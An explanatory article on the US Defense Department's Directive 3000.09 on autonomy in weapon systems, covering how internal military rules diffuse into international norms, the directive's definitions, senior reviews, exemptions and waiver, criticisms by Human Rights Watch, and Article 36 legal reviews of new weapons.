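# How Internal Military Rules on AI Become International Norms Without a Treaty

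## Directives, norms and how a rule can spread without a treaty

Some of the written orders that govern armed forces now cover artificial intelligence. The best known is Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The department (the Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025) issued it in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive binds nobody outside the Pentagon, and no treaty on autonomous weapons obliged anyone else to adopt similar rules. Even so, similar language and approval steps have appeared in diplomatic declarations, allied militaries' policies and contracts with technology companies. It is uncertain how far these rules came from the Pentagon's, and how far any of them affect the weapons that are built or used.

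Rules written for one army have spread without a treaty before. In 1863, during the American Civil War, the Union army issued instructions on the treatment of prisoners, civilians and enemy property, drafted by the jurist Francis Lieber. According to the Library of Congress' *The Lieber Code* (2018), the Prussian army translated the code and gave it to its own soldiers as a guideline in the war of 1870 against France, and eight other European states published similar manuals between 1871 and 1896. The code also became the basis of the declaration agreed at a conference in Brussels in 1874, and through it of the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907. The rules had been spreading for more than thirty years before the first of these conventions.

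### What an internal directive is

A directive is an order from the head of a department to the people who work there. The Pentagon's rulebook for such documents, the Department of War's *DoW Instruction 5025.01, DoW Issuances Program* (2026), defines a directive as a document that sets policy, assigns responsibilities and delegates authority to the department's own components, such as the military services, the combatant commands and the defence agencies. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary may approve a new directive, and it may be no longer than twelve pages unless it is the charter of an office or agency.

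Under the same rulebook, officials who want to bind the public or other government agencies must take the requirement out of the directive and publish it as a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations. Such rules carry the force of law, as the Congressional Research Service explains, and an agency must give the public notice and a chance to comment before issuing one. A directive requires none of these steps, but it binds only the department's staff. A weapons maker, a foreign government or a civilian in a war zone ordinarily gains no right from it that a court would enforce.

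Metzger and Stack argue in *Internal Administrative Law* that internal directives are the critical means agencies use to shape their officials' discretion, and that they deserve to be called law. According to Columbia Law School's account of their work, officials regard these directives as binding. But some courts have held that an agency's guidance cannot bind even its low-level officials, according to *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms*, an article in the Yale Law Journal. In a military department, the chain of command probably settles most such doubts before they reach a court.

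The head of a department can withdraw a directive as well as issue one. The responsible office must review each directive every year and check that it agrees with the law and with "the policies of the current administration". It should reissue or cancel the document within ten years. The chief of staff of the responsible office may approve a cancellation if nobody in the department contests it. A contested cancellation needs approval from an official at least as senior as the one who signed the original. The Secretary can also set policy by memorandum, outside this process. Congress has no vote at any of these points, though it can pass a statute on the same subject.

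| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal directive | The head of one department | That department's staff | The department rewrites or cancels it |
| Statute | A legislature | Anyone under the state's jurisdiction whom it addresses | The legislature amends or repeals it |
| Treaty | States, by negotiation and ratification | The states that join | The parties amend it, or one of them withdraws |
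| Customary international law | States, by a general practice that they believe the law requires | All states, except any that objected persistently while the rule was forming | Practice and belief shift, usually slowly |
| Soft law | States or organisations, through declarations, codes and guidelines | Nobody legally, though it carries political weight | Its authors revise it, or a state stops honouring it |

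A rule that many ministries copy becomes customary law only if states follow it because they believe international law requires it. A ministry that follows a rule because its own policy requires it has given no sign of that belief. A hundred ministries could adopt the same approval procedure this way without creating customary law. Soft law is easier to create, since governments need only agree on a text. The US-led Political Declaration on military AI of 2023 is an example.

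### Norms and their life cycle

A rule can govern behaviour without any of these legal forms. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), the standard account, defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. The word "appropriate" separates a norm from a habit, because people who break a norm meet disapproval and usually feel they have to explain themselves. These reactions make norms detectable. For example, the United States kept using land mines in South Korea in the 1990s but justified doing so, and Finnemore and Sikkink read the justification as proof that Washington recognised an emerging norm against the mines. A de facto norm is a rule that draws these reactions when broken, although no law binds anyone to it.

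The land-mine case also shows why they distinguish a norm from the behaviour it is supposed to govern. The United States acknowledged the norm but still used the mines.

Regulative norms restrain conduct, while constitutive norms create the categories in which people act and argue. A definition is constitutive. If a ministry defines "autonomous weapon system" and its critics use that definition to demand a ban, they spread the ministry's vocabulary without spreading its policy.

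Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, people with strong views about proper conduct, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade a leading group of states. Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker, was one. After his experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859, he helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, and the first Geneva Convention followed. Many norms never get past this stage, but once enough states accept one, it passes a tipping point and enters a cascade, in which governments adopt it quickly and without much pressure at home. They do so to gain legitimacy, to fit in with their peers, or because their leaders want others to think well of them. In the last stage, internalisation, hardly anyone debates the rule any more.

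A norm rarely reaches its tipping point before a third of all states have adopted it, which today would be about 64 United Nations members. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, roughly a third of those then in existence, and about forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. The campaign to ban anti-personnel mines moved far faster. Sixty states supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the Ottawa treaty that December. The one-third threshold is a loose observed pattern, and Finnemore and Sikkink say that nobody had a theory of why tipping happens or a way to predict it.

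Some states also matter more than others. A "critical" state is one whose absence would compromise the norm's purpose. For land mines, the producers mattered most, and British and French support in mid-1997 probably helped set off the cascade. By the same reasoning, the critical states for autonomous weapons are those that build them. Endorsements from sixty-four countries with no such weapons would meet the numerical threshold but change little. However, a cascade does not need every critical state, since the land-mine treaty went ahead without the United States.

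An internal military rule fits the first stage awkwardly, because its drafters want to manage their own staff and may not be thinking about persuading other governments. But Finnemore and Sikkink observe that many international norms began as domestic ones, which entrepreneurs of various kinds then carried abroad. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman wanted the US government to take on that role. Writing for the Hoover Institution, they urged Washington to resist its habit of secrecy about military technology, since it had an interest in shaping the "normative terrain" on which it would later have to operate. In *A Policy Paper on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the website Lawfare, they likewise argued that the United States should insist on legal weapons reviews (checks that a new weapon can be used lawfully) for everyone. The US government had internal processes meant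 to give those reviews substance.

A norm can also spread without anyone campaigning for it. In *Transnational diffusion*, a survey of the research, Gilardi (2012) recounts Susan Hyde's argument about election monitoring. Governments that meant to hold honest elections invited foreign observers to show that they did. Once enough governments had done this, refusing observers looked like admitting fraud, so governments with less honest intentions invited them too. By 2006, observers were present at more than 80 percent of elections outside the consolidated democracies. A published approval process for autonomous weapons could become a similar signal if other governments came to see its absence as a bad sign.

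### Four mechanisms of diffusion

The life cycle describes the stages of a norm's spread but is less useful for explaining why a particular ministry would adopt a particular rule. A separate literature on diffusion addresses that question. In *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) say that a policy diffuses when governments' decisions depend systematically on other governments' earlier choices. They distinguish four mechanisms: coercion, competition, learning and emulation.

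Coercion means that a stronger state changes what a weaker one stands to gain or lose. A ministry might adopt its supplier's review procedure because the supplier will not sell it armed drones otherwise. Anyone who alleges coercion has to identify the coercer, show that it wanted the policy, and trace how it applied pressure. Gilardi doubts that coercion belongs under diffusion, because the influence runs down a hierarchy rather than between equals, but he keeps it on the list because much of the literature does.

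Competition spreads rules between rivals of similar standing. If a country's arms exporters are losing orders to a neighbour whose weapons come with certified tests, its ministry may bring in the same tests. Competition can also weaken rules, as when a ministry drops an approval step because an adversary fields weapons faster without one. Companies sometimes help spread stricter rules. Gilardi describes the "California effect", named after that state's strict rules on car emissions. Manufacturers had to meet the rules to keep an important market, and a firm that has already paid to comply has a reason to want equally strict rules at home.

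A ministry learns when it changes its mind about what works. For example, it might see that another country's tests caught dangerous faults at a bearable cost, and then write its own tests. Adoption that follows visible success is evidence of learning. The lesson may still be false, as when several Latin American governments copied Chile's 1981 pension privatisation after a dramatic rise in Chilean savings. Gilardi notes that the rise turned out to have mainly other causes.

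Emulation does not require evidence that a policy works. A ministry that owns no autonomous weapons may publish a policy on them because the armed forces it admires have one. Simmons and colleagues cite governments that embraced new international norms for symbolic reasons, even though they could not begin to implement them.

Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons found strong support for competition and emulation in the conclusion to their later book. They were sceptical of fully rational learning because it requires more information than governments have. Their cases were economic and political reforms such as tax cuts and privatisation, so the finding may not apply to weapons. Learning should, if anything, be harder with weapons, since armies often keep test results secret. The mechanisms also overlap. A small ally that copies a large one may be under pressure or simply impressed, and it is seldom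 possible to tell which from the text of its new rule.

### Telling diffusion from convergence

All four mechanisms presuppose that one government influenced another, so that influence must be established first. Simmons and colleagues take as their null hypothesis that each government decided alone, for its own reasons. Convergence means only that policies grow more alike. Gilardi insists that it is an outcome, whereas diffusion is a process that may or may not lead to it. The rival explanation to diffusion is independent convergence, in which states arrive at similar rules without reference to each other.

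This rival explanation is a serious one for military AI. Cheap drones and image-recognition software reached many armies within a few years of each other. Most of those armies already worked under the same treaties on the conduct of war, and their engineers faced the same unreliable software. Lawyers in different countries could have independently written that a commander stays responsible and that somebody must test the weapon before it is used. The statistician Francis Galton raised the general difficulty in 1889 about a comparison of marriage customs across societies, noting that some of the customs might be "duplicate copies of the same original".

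Four kinds of evidence help to distinguish copying from independent responses to a shared shock. Timing is the weakest. A copy must come after its original, but a shared shock also produces similar policies within a few years. Borrowed wording is better evidence, especially if the phrase is unusual, though two ministries may both have taken it from a third text. A documented channel, such as a translation, a liaison officer or a drafting committee, proves contact but doesn't show that the contact influenced the policy. The strongest evidence is a feature that the adopter did not need. Gilardi cites an example from Jason Sharman's research on tax blacklists. Venezuela copied Mexico's legislation so literally that its own law referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature and its list of tax havens included Venezuela, as Mexico's had.

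The Lieber Code does fairly well by these tests. Prussia's translation provides both a documented channel and borrowed wording. There is also a channel to the treaties. According to an essay from the American Academy in Berlin, Imperial Russia drew on the army regulations of the American Civil War when it drafted the preparatory texts for both the Brussels conference of 1874 and the Hague conference of 1899. The evidence for the national manuals is less clear. Only the Dutch manual (1871) came before Brussels. The French (1877), Swiss (1878), Serbian (1879), Spanish (1882), British (1884), Portuguese (1890) and Italian (1896) manuals came later, so their drafters could have worked from the Brussels text without reading the Lieber Code. That would still be diffusion from the same origin, but indirect. The dates alone don't show that each army copied the Americans directly.

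### Three depths of adoption

A state can take up a rule without doing much about it. Adoption has three depths, and each calls for its own evidence.

A state adopts a rule in words when it endorses it, by signing a declaration or repeating the rule's wording in a speech. It adopts the rule in procedure when the rule enters an approval process, so that a project cannot proceed until a named office signs. It adopts the rule in conduct when the rule changes what the state builds or uses. The evidence would be a weapon redesigned, delayed or never fielded because of the rule.

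Research on subjects other than weapons suggests that the gaps between these depths are wide. Simmons and colleagues cite a study by David Strang and Patricia Chang of treaties under which governments promised welfare rights to their people. Many countries ratified the treaties, but welfare spending rose afterwards only in developed countries. Gilardi reports something similar for labour rights. Countries that trade heavily with partners who protect workers well tend to strengthen their own protections, but more in the laws they pass than in how they carry them out. Outsiders could inspect the results in both cases. They can seldom inspect a military programme, and a government that expects no inspection has less reason to go beyond words.

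States need not pass through the depths in order. An army may hold back a weapon for its own reasons, with no published rule, and a ministry may set up a review office without mentioning it abroad. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that procedure can come first, because new procedures create new political processes that "can lead to gradual and inadvertent normative, ideational, and political convergence". On that view, officials who review weapons every month may develop convictions about them that nobody held when the office opened.

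### Why procedures may travel more easily than bans

Anderson (2016), in *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?*, describes the two ends of the debate over regulating autonomous weapons. One is a new treaty that bans them. The other is shared norms that emerge among states and their militaries as they carry out legal weapons reviews, which a treaty may or may not codify later.

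A procedure has practical advantages in that contest. The state must examine a weapon before fielding it, but it keeps the weapon and makes the final decision. A ministry can adopt a review procedure without waiting for parliament. It needn't wait for rival states either, because a review gives an adversary much less of an opening than disarmament would. If the ministry already reviews weapons for legality, it has staff and forms to build on. Gilardi also cites a finding by Kurt Weyland that favours detailed procedures: governments copy a concrete model more faithfully than a general principle, which each tends to carry out in its own way.

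Other findings favour bans. According to Finnemore and Sikkink, clear and specific norms are more likely to take hold than ambiguous and complex ones, and few rules are clearer than a total ban. They also report that norms against bodily harm to innocent people spread across borders especially well when the chain from cause to injury is short. Land mines fitted that description, and the campaign against them secured a treaty within months of the tipping point. With an approval process inside a ministry, campaigners have no such direct injury to show the public. Any advantage the process has comes from requiring less of the states that adopt it, so a long list of adopters is weak evidence that any of them has given something up.

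## What the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires

The Pentagon has had an approval process for autonomous weapons since November 2012, when Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). At the time, no other country had published such a detailed policy on these weapons. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is 24 pages long, up from 15, and keeps most of the original's substance. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the original, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz headed the office that rewrote it. Officers, journalists and campaigners have often misread the directive, and both men have published explanations of its wording.

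### Who picks the target

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects its own targets, but a person can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only what an operator has selected. It may do nearly everything else by itself, such as finding and tracking possible targets, choosing when to fire and steering to impact. Homing missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely that only the selected targets will be in view when the seeker switches on.

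None of these definitions depends on artificial intelligence. The Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone that hunts radars by itself, needed only traditional software, Gregory Allen notes in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

An operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target, but the 2012 text did not define that phrase. On a loose reading, an officer could have sent a drone to attack every tank of a certain model in a valley and still called it semi-autonomous. The 2023 text rules this out, because a specific target group can be a particular formation of tanks but not a type of tank. In *NOTEWORTHY*, a line-by-line commentary, Scharre (2023) calls this the most significant clarification in the new text.

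Some cases are still unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, they could be either attacking the group the operator selected or selecting their own targets.

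A weapon's category also depends on how the military intends to use it. The Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself, and by some measures it could count as autonomous. But an operator must make the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive that Just Security cites, so the drone is semi-autonomous when used this way.

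### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 rewrite left this requirement unchanged. The directive does not contain the phrase "in the loop", although people often take the requirement to mean that a human must approve each attack. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that the phrase was left out intentionally.

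Horowitz uses "judgment" to mean an informed decision, made before anyone uses force, by someone who is accountable for it. That decision can come well before the weapon finds its target. He imagines an air-to-air missile for a battle in which communications have failed. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then looks for a target with image-recognition software and cannot be recalled. He thinks this meets the standard because people decided to use force and to fire this weapon, as they do with the radar-guided missiles already in service. He thinks an autonomous tank would be much harder to approve. It would encounter so many kinds of targets and surroundings that it would probably need close oversight and a narrower mission.

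A US government paper of August 2018, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes, calls "appropriate" "a flexible term" because the right level of judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The research service adds that human judgment requires people to take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually.

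On its own, a standard this flexible would exclude very little. A related, more concrete requirement is that a weapon must finish its attacks within a time period and, since 2023, a geographic area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must break off or ask for further instructions. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. However, the directive sets no maximum time or area, so it still allows a long search over a wide area if the commander intends one.

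A separate, stricter policy covers nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions on using them.

### Testing and the two senior reviews

Every weapon the directive covers must pass tests, whichever purchasing route it takes. Testers check its hardware and software, run it under realistic conditions against an adaptive adversary, and look for unanticipated behaviour. If the weapon uses AI, they also check that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it on new data. The directive sets no maximum failure rate and leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to later work under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission.

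Autonomous weapons that fit none of the directive's exemptions also need senior review before formal development and again before fielding. Each review involves three officials, and all three must approve.

| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics; Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
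| Approval before fielding | The same three officials | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Conditions to verify | Five before development, six before fielding | Seven before development, seven before fielding |

Formal development starts late, at a decision point called Milestone B for major programmes and after the preliminary design review for others. Horowitz stresses that the directive puts no limits on the research, prototyping and experiments that come before it. In early 2023, even the most advanced US projects were still at that earlier stage, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a drone meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The directive does apply once a prototype goes into operational use, because its 2023 definition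 of fielding covers any weapon used operationally.

At the first review, the officials examine a design and a set of plans. They must verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that it keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. A condition added in 2023 requires the design and planned use of the weapon to account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. By the second review, tests must have shown how the weapon performs and that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. Operators must have adequate training, and the final legal review must be complete.

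In his 2025 article, Horowitz calls this process "a simple checklist" built on existing rules. But he called it "a huge bureaucratic lift" in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), the transcript of an interview he gave while still in office. Both descriptions may be fair. Most of the conditions would apply to any weapon, but few weapons need two rounds of approval from two under secretaries and the country's second-highest-ranking officer.

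Under the 2012 text, a programme manager might not have known where to apply. Under the 2023 text, requests go to the Under Secretary for Policy, and a new working group advises the senior officials who decide on them. Its members come from the offices for testing, AI, acquisition, research and legal affairs and from the Joint Staff. If a military service asks, the group also advises whether a weapon needs review. A new flowchart breaks that question into a few yes-or-no steps, and the department's purchasing rules must now require programmes to document any claim to an exemption. Scharre explains that the purchasing process previously did not include this check, so a weapon could have gone through without anyone asking whether it needed review.

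### Exemptions and the waiver

Four groups of weapons skip senior review, though they still need the ordinary tests and a legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment;
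- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force on equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, added in 2023, is loosely worded. Scharre notes that, unlike the exemption for crewed platforms, it isn't limited to local defence against sudden or massed attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" it. A robot dog carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon, and if it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without any prior senior review. The tanks would count as equipment even with crews inside.

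The rewrite also widened the exemption for weapons that defend bases and crewed ships. The 2012 text covered only weapons located with the people they defended, who could shut them down by hand. The weapon can now be elsewhere on a network. Breaking Defense infers that it could keep firing if the network failed and its remote supervisor lost contact. That would be hard to reconcile with the definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which must be designed so that operators can intervene, including when the weapon fails.

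In cases of "urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review. The 2012 directive had the three approving officials request the waiver and did not allow the legal review to be waived. Since 2023, any one of the four officials now involved can request it. The 2023 waiver clause no longer makes an exception for the legal review, but a separate paragraph still requires the military services to conduct one for any such weapon they buy or modify. The testing rules also fall outside the waiver, so the weapon would still have to be tested, but no senior official would have to check the testing or the legal review.

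### When the software changes

An approved weapon may soon change, especially if it uses machine learning, because engineers update such software by training it on new data. In his 2022 commentary for CSIS, Allen worried that every retraining might require another senior review and make an already difficult approval process impossible. He suggested that officials approve the procedures for retraining and testing, and list in advance which new features would need another review.

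The 2023 directive requires a new senior review of a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved, so much that they fall outside the approval. The directive does not define "substantially". Retraining that only helps a drone recognise the same radars in worse weather would probably not need a new review, but an update that let it attack trucks probably would.

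Smaller changes still require tests to confirm that critical safety features work as before. If an update creates a new operating state, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order further tests of how the weapon behaves in it. The 2012 text made those tests mandatory. To compensate for making them optional, the 2023 text adds monitoring after fielding, so that the services notice when a change in the weapon or its surroundings calls for more testing.

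### Three systems under the rules

The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. A person normally controls it, but when missiles or aircraft arrive faster than anyone can track them, the operator can switch it to automatic. In that mode it selects and engages targets by itself, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the directive. It needs no senior review because a person supervises it and it defends a crewed ship against equipment such as missiles and aircraft. Horowitz finds human judgment in both the command to use the gun and the operator's decision to switch modes. Mounting a supervised gun on an uncrewed vessel to defend it against equipment would have required senior review under the 2012 text, but the current text does not require it. Setting the gun to fire automatically at people would require senior review under either version.

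The Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that flies over an area until it finds something to attack, then destroys itself on impact. It can circle for up to nine hours, listening for signals that match a library of enemy radars, before it dives on the source. A US service that wanted one would need approval before formal development and again before fielding, or a waiver. No operator selects a particular radar, and the library doesn't count as a selection because a type of target is not a specific target group. The Harpy also attacks with explosives and isn't defending a base or a vehicle, so no exemption applies. If the service bought the drone ready-made, it might need only the second approval, since the requirement for both applies to weapons that the Pentagon develops and then fields.

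A loitering munition that waits for an operator to select each target is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. But if its designers intend it to choose targets itself after jamming cuts the link to the operator, it has an autonomous mode and loses that exemption. The 2012 directive addressed lost communications explicitly, while the 2023 version covers them only under its general rule.

Software that only recommends targets is the hardest of these systems to classify. Suppose a programme at headquarters sifts through drone footage and gives a commander a ranked list of buildings to strike. The directive covers only weapon systems, and this programme fires nothing, so it is most likely exempt from all the directive's rules, including those on testing and on clear displays for operators. If engineers build the same function into an armed drone, the directive applies, because it lists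 showing possible targets to an operator as a task of semi-autonomous weapons. Neither case requires senior review as long as a person selects the targets.

Just Security finds it unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders would fit in the directive, and notes that AI already advises on such decisions in the war in Iran. The gap matters because a commander who approves a long list in a few minutes may exercise less judgment than the Phalanx operator does. The White House ordered an update of the directive in 2026, which gives the Pentagon a chance to address this.

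### How officers misread the policy

In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who was responsible for requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an attack. "He is simply wrong", Allen wrote for CSIS. The directive allows autonomy in defence against drones, Pelini's own field, and exempts much of it from senior review. Allen also criticised General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, who said that lethal force against a person had to involve a human decision. Murray was less clearly wrong, because he was describing where he himself drew the line, which he correctly thought was "well within" current policy. But the press reported his line as the official rule.

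People both inside and outside the Pentagon misread the 2012 directive. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, recalls that Human Rights Watch described it as the world's first moratorium on fully autonomous weapons. The moratorium's supposed time limit was only the ten-year review that applies to every Pentagon directive. Some leaders within the department thought the senior review requirement was a barrier to developing such weapons. According to Horowitz, a main purpose of the rewrite was to clear up this confusion.

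If these accounts are right, the 2012 text may have restrained the Pentagon partly because its own staff thought it was stricter than it was. Clearer rules would then make it easier to develop autonomous weapons. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that he thought the new text was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light". The confusion also makes it harder to trace the directive's influence abroad. A foreign officer who learned the policy from American colleagues could have gone home believing that the United States required a human in the loop, which it never did.

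### The public record of reviews

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". The Congressional Research Service reported the same month that no weapon was known to have gone through it, since the United States was not known to be developing weapons of this kind. Allen wrote in 2022 that no Pentagon organisation had even tried to take a weapon through the review. In March 2023 Kahn saw no evidence that this had changed.

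Breaking Defense noted that the spokesperson's statement could mean either that no programme had the features that trigger a review, or that the Deputy Secretary had waived the review for those that did. The first seems more likely. The best-known US weapons that picked their own targets were defensive and therefore exempt, and the most advanced new projects had not reached formal development. Some programmes may also have avoided autonomy because their managers believed the policy forbade it.

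Officials became less forthcoming after the rewrite. At a briefing for campaigners on 30 January 2023, one declined to confirm whether any weapon had gone through review. That August a senior Pentagon specialist in autonomy said of the process, "We have started that", and indicated that the details were classified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. In September a spokesperson again refused to discuss any particular weapon. The August remark is the best public sign that the Pentagon has used senior review, but it is weak evidence because the specialist was not named and identified no weapon, and "started" could mean anything from setting up the working group to holding a full review.

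The March 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service's primer no longer includes the sentence about reviews and doesn't replace it with a new finding. Four months later, Just Security knew of no reports that the US military had fielded an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and of no Pentagon statement denying it. Congress now requires reports on approvals, so lawmakers may know more than the public does. A foreign ministry that wants to copy the process can read all its conditions but can't find a published case of a weapon that passed or failed. Without such cases, other governments can't easily base a decision to adopt senior review on evidence that it works.

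### What Human Rights Watch objects to

Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign in 2012, objects that neither version of the directive explains what an "appropriate level" of judgment is or who decides. Horowitz responds to a related demand, for "meaningful human control". He writes that the US government has consistently opposed that phrase because it implies more supervision than many existing precision-guided weapons have, let alone unguided ones. This is a reasonable argument against requiring close control of every weapon, but it does not address who decides what level is appropriate. Three senior officials decide for a weapon that reaches senior review, but no official outside the normal purchasing process has to make that judgment for an exempt weapon.

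Human Rights Watch also finds some of the new wording weaker. The 2012 directive required tests to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, while the 2023 version requires them to "provide sufficient confidence" of it. Scharre agrees that this is a softer requirement. Human Rights Watch also objects that the drafters deleted a reference to "loss of control" of a weapon to unauthorised parties. A Pentagon official said they deleted it for technical accuracy, because people kept asking how control differed from judgment. The deletion probably weakens protection against hackers very little, since the 2023 text still requires safeguards against interference by unauthorised parties. But the deleted phrase contained "control", a word that US diplomats have opposed in international talks on these weapons.

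The drafters have said less in defence of the waiver. Human Rights Watch calls it a loophole, and Scharre himself describes it as an escape clause from the whole approval process. Horowitz's article on myths about the directive does not mention the waiver.

Human Rights Watch also considers the policy too narrow because it applies only to the Pentagon. It does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones, or the police or border forces. A Pentagon directive cannot bind other agencies, so Human Rights Watch wants a national law or a government-wide policy.

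The organisation's deepest objection is that the directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. It wants to prohibit weapons that operate without meaningful human control and any autonomous weapon that targets people. Horowitz confirms that the directive contains no such ban, but argues that a weapon that could not be used lawfully would fail its legal review. He also thinks it is easier to show that a weapon can recognise enemy ships or aircraft than to show that it can tell whether a particular person is a combatant. If he is right, the existing tests may keep autonomous weapons that target people out of service for now. Unlike a ban, that protection would weaken as the technology improved.

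## Legal reviews of new weapons and how far they have spread

Horowitz's argument that an unlawful weapon would fail its legal review relies on a procedure the Pentagon has required its lawyers to carry out since 1974, almost forty years before the directive. The Pentagon keeps legal review separate from senior review, which is a policy decision. A treaty requires most other states to conduct legal reviews, so their record gives some idea of how much a treaty would affect the spread of a military procedure.

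### From national rules to Article 36

A duty to review new weapons appeared as early as the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which renounced small explosive projectiles (Buchan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*). National review procedures came much later. The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes those of nine countries. The two oldest, in Sweden and the United States, date from 1974.

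Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions was adopted in 1977. Government experts preparing for the negotiations already worried about an automated battlefield on which soldiers would matter less and less, according to Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). Some states wanted an international body to judge new weapons, but few supported the idea, and the negotiators left the task to each state. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances", but the Protocol does not specify how to do this.

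It is unclear whether the drafters of Article 36 drew on the Swedish or American procedure. There is better evidence that the article influenced later national procedures. The Netherlands set up a review commission in 1978 to implement Article 36, and Britain introduced formal reviews when it ratified the Protocol in 1998. Norway, Belgium and Germany also cited Article 36 as the reason for their current procedures.

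The United States never joined the Protocol. It has said that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law", and its military manual describes legal reviews as a matter of policy. The policy is meant to keep American weapons consistent with US law and with the treaties and customary rules that bind the country. Those rules forbid some weapons, such as inherently indiscriminate ones, so the Pentagon has good reason to check a design before buying it in large numbers. Israel, which is also outside the Protocol, calls legal reviews the best instrument for ensuring that a state uses only lawful weapons, but does not call them compulsory.

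Neither country's practice therefore does much to make Article 36 customary law. Buchan still thinks a narrower duty binds every state. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to respect the law of war and ensure that others respect it, and he argues that a state can't do this without checking weapons before fielding them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also derives a duty to review from this obligation. The duty Buchan describes would not require reviews during early research, as Article 36 does, or cover rules outside the law of war.

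### How a review works

Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle that selects targets using programmed criteria and attacks them with a machine gun. Its review would begin with a file from the office that wants to develop or buy it. Germany asks for a full technical description, including the weapon's intended use, actual effects, reliability and remaining risks. The file also covers effects on the environment and, where relevant, medical opinions on injuries. Dutch reviewers never accept a manufacturer's assurance that a weapon is lawful, and they can request more tests. They would presumably want to know how often the vehicle mistakes civilians for combatants, and under what conditions.

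The lawyers then compare the weapon with the law. American reviewers generally ask three questions:

- Does the weapon belong to a class that a specific rule prohibits, as treaties do for chemical weapons?
- Is it inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody can direct it at a military target?
- Is its intended use calculated to cause superfluous injury, meaning suffering that serves no military purpose?

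Legal reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use, because a soldier could misuse almost any weapon. Countries differ over how much law they consider beyond the law of war. Belgium's reviewers take account of the right to life under the European Convention on Human Rights, while American reviewers usually leave human rights law out.

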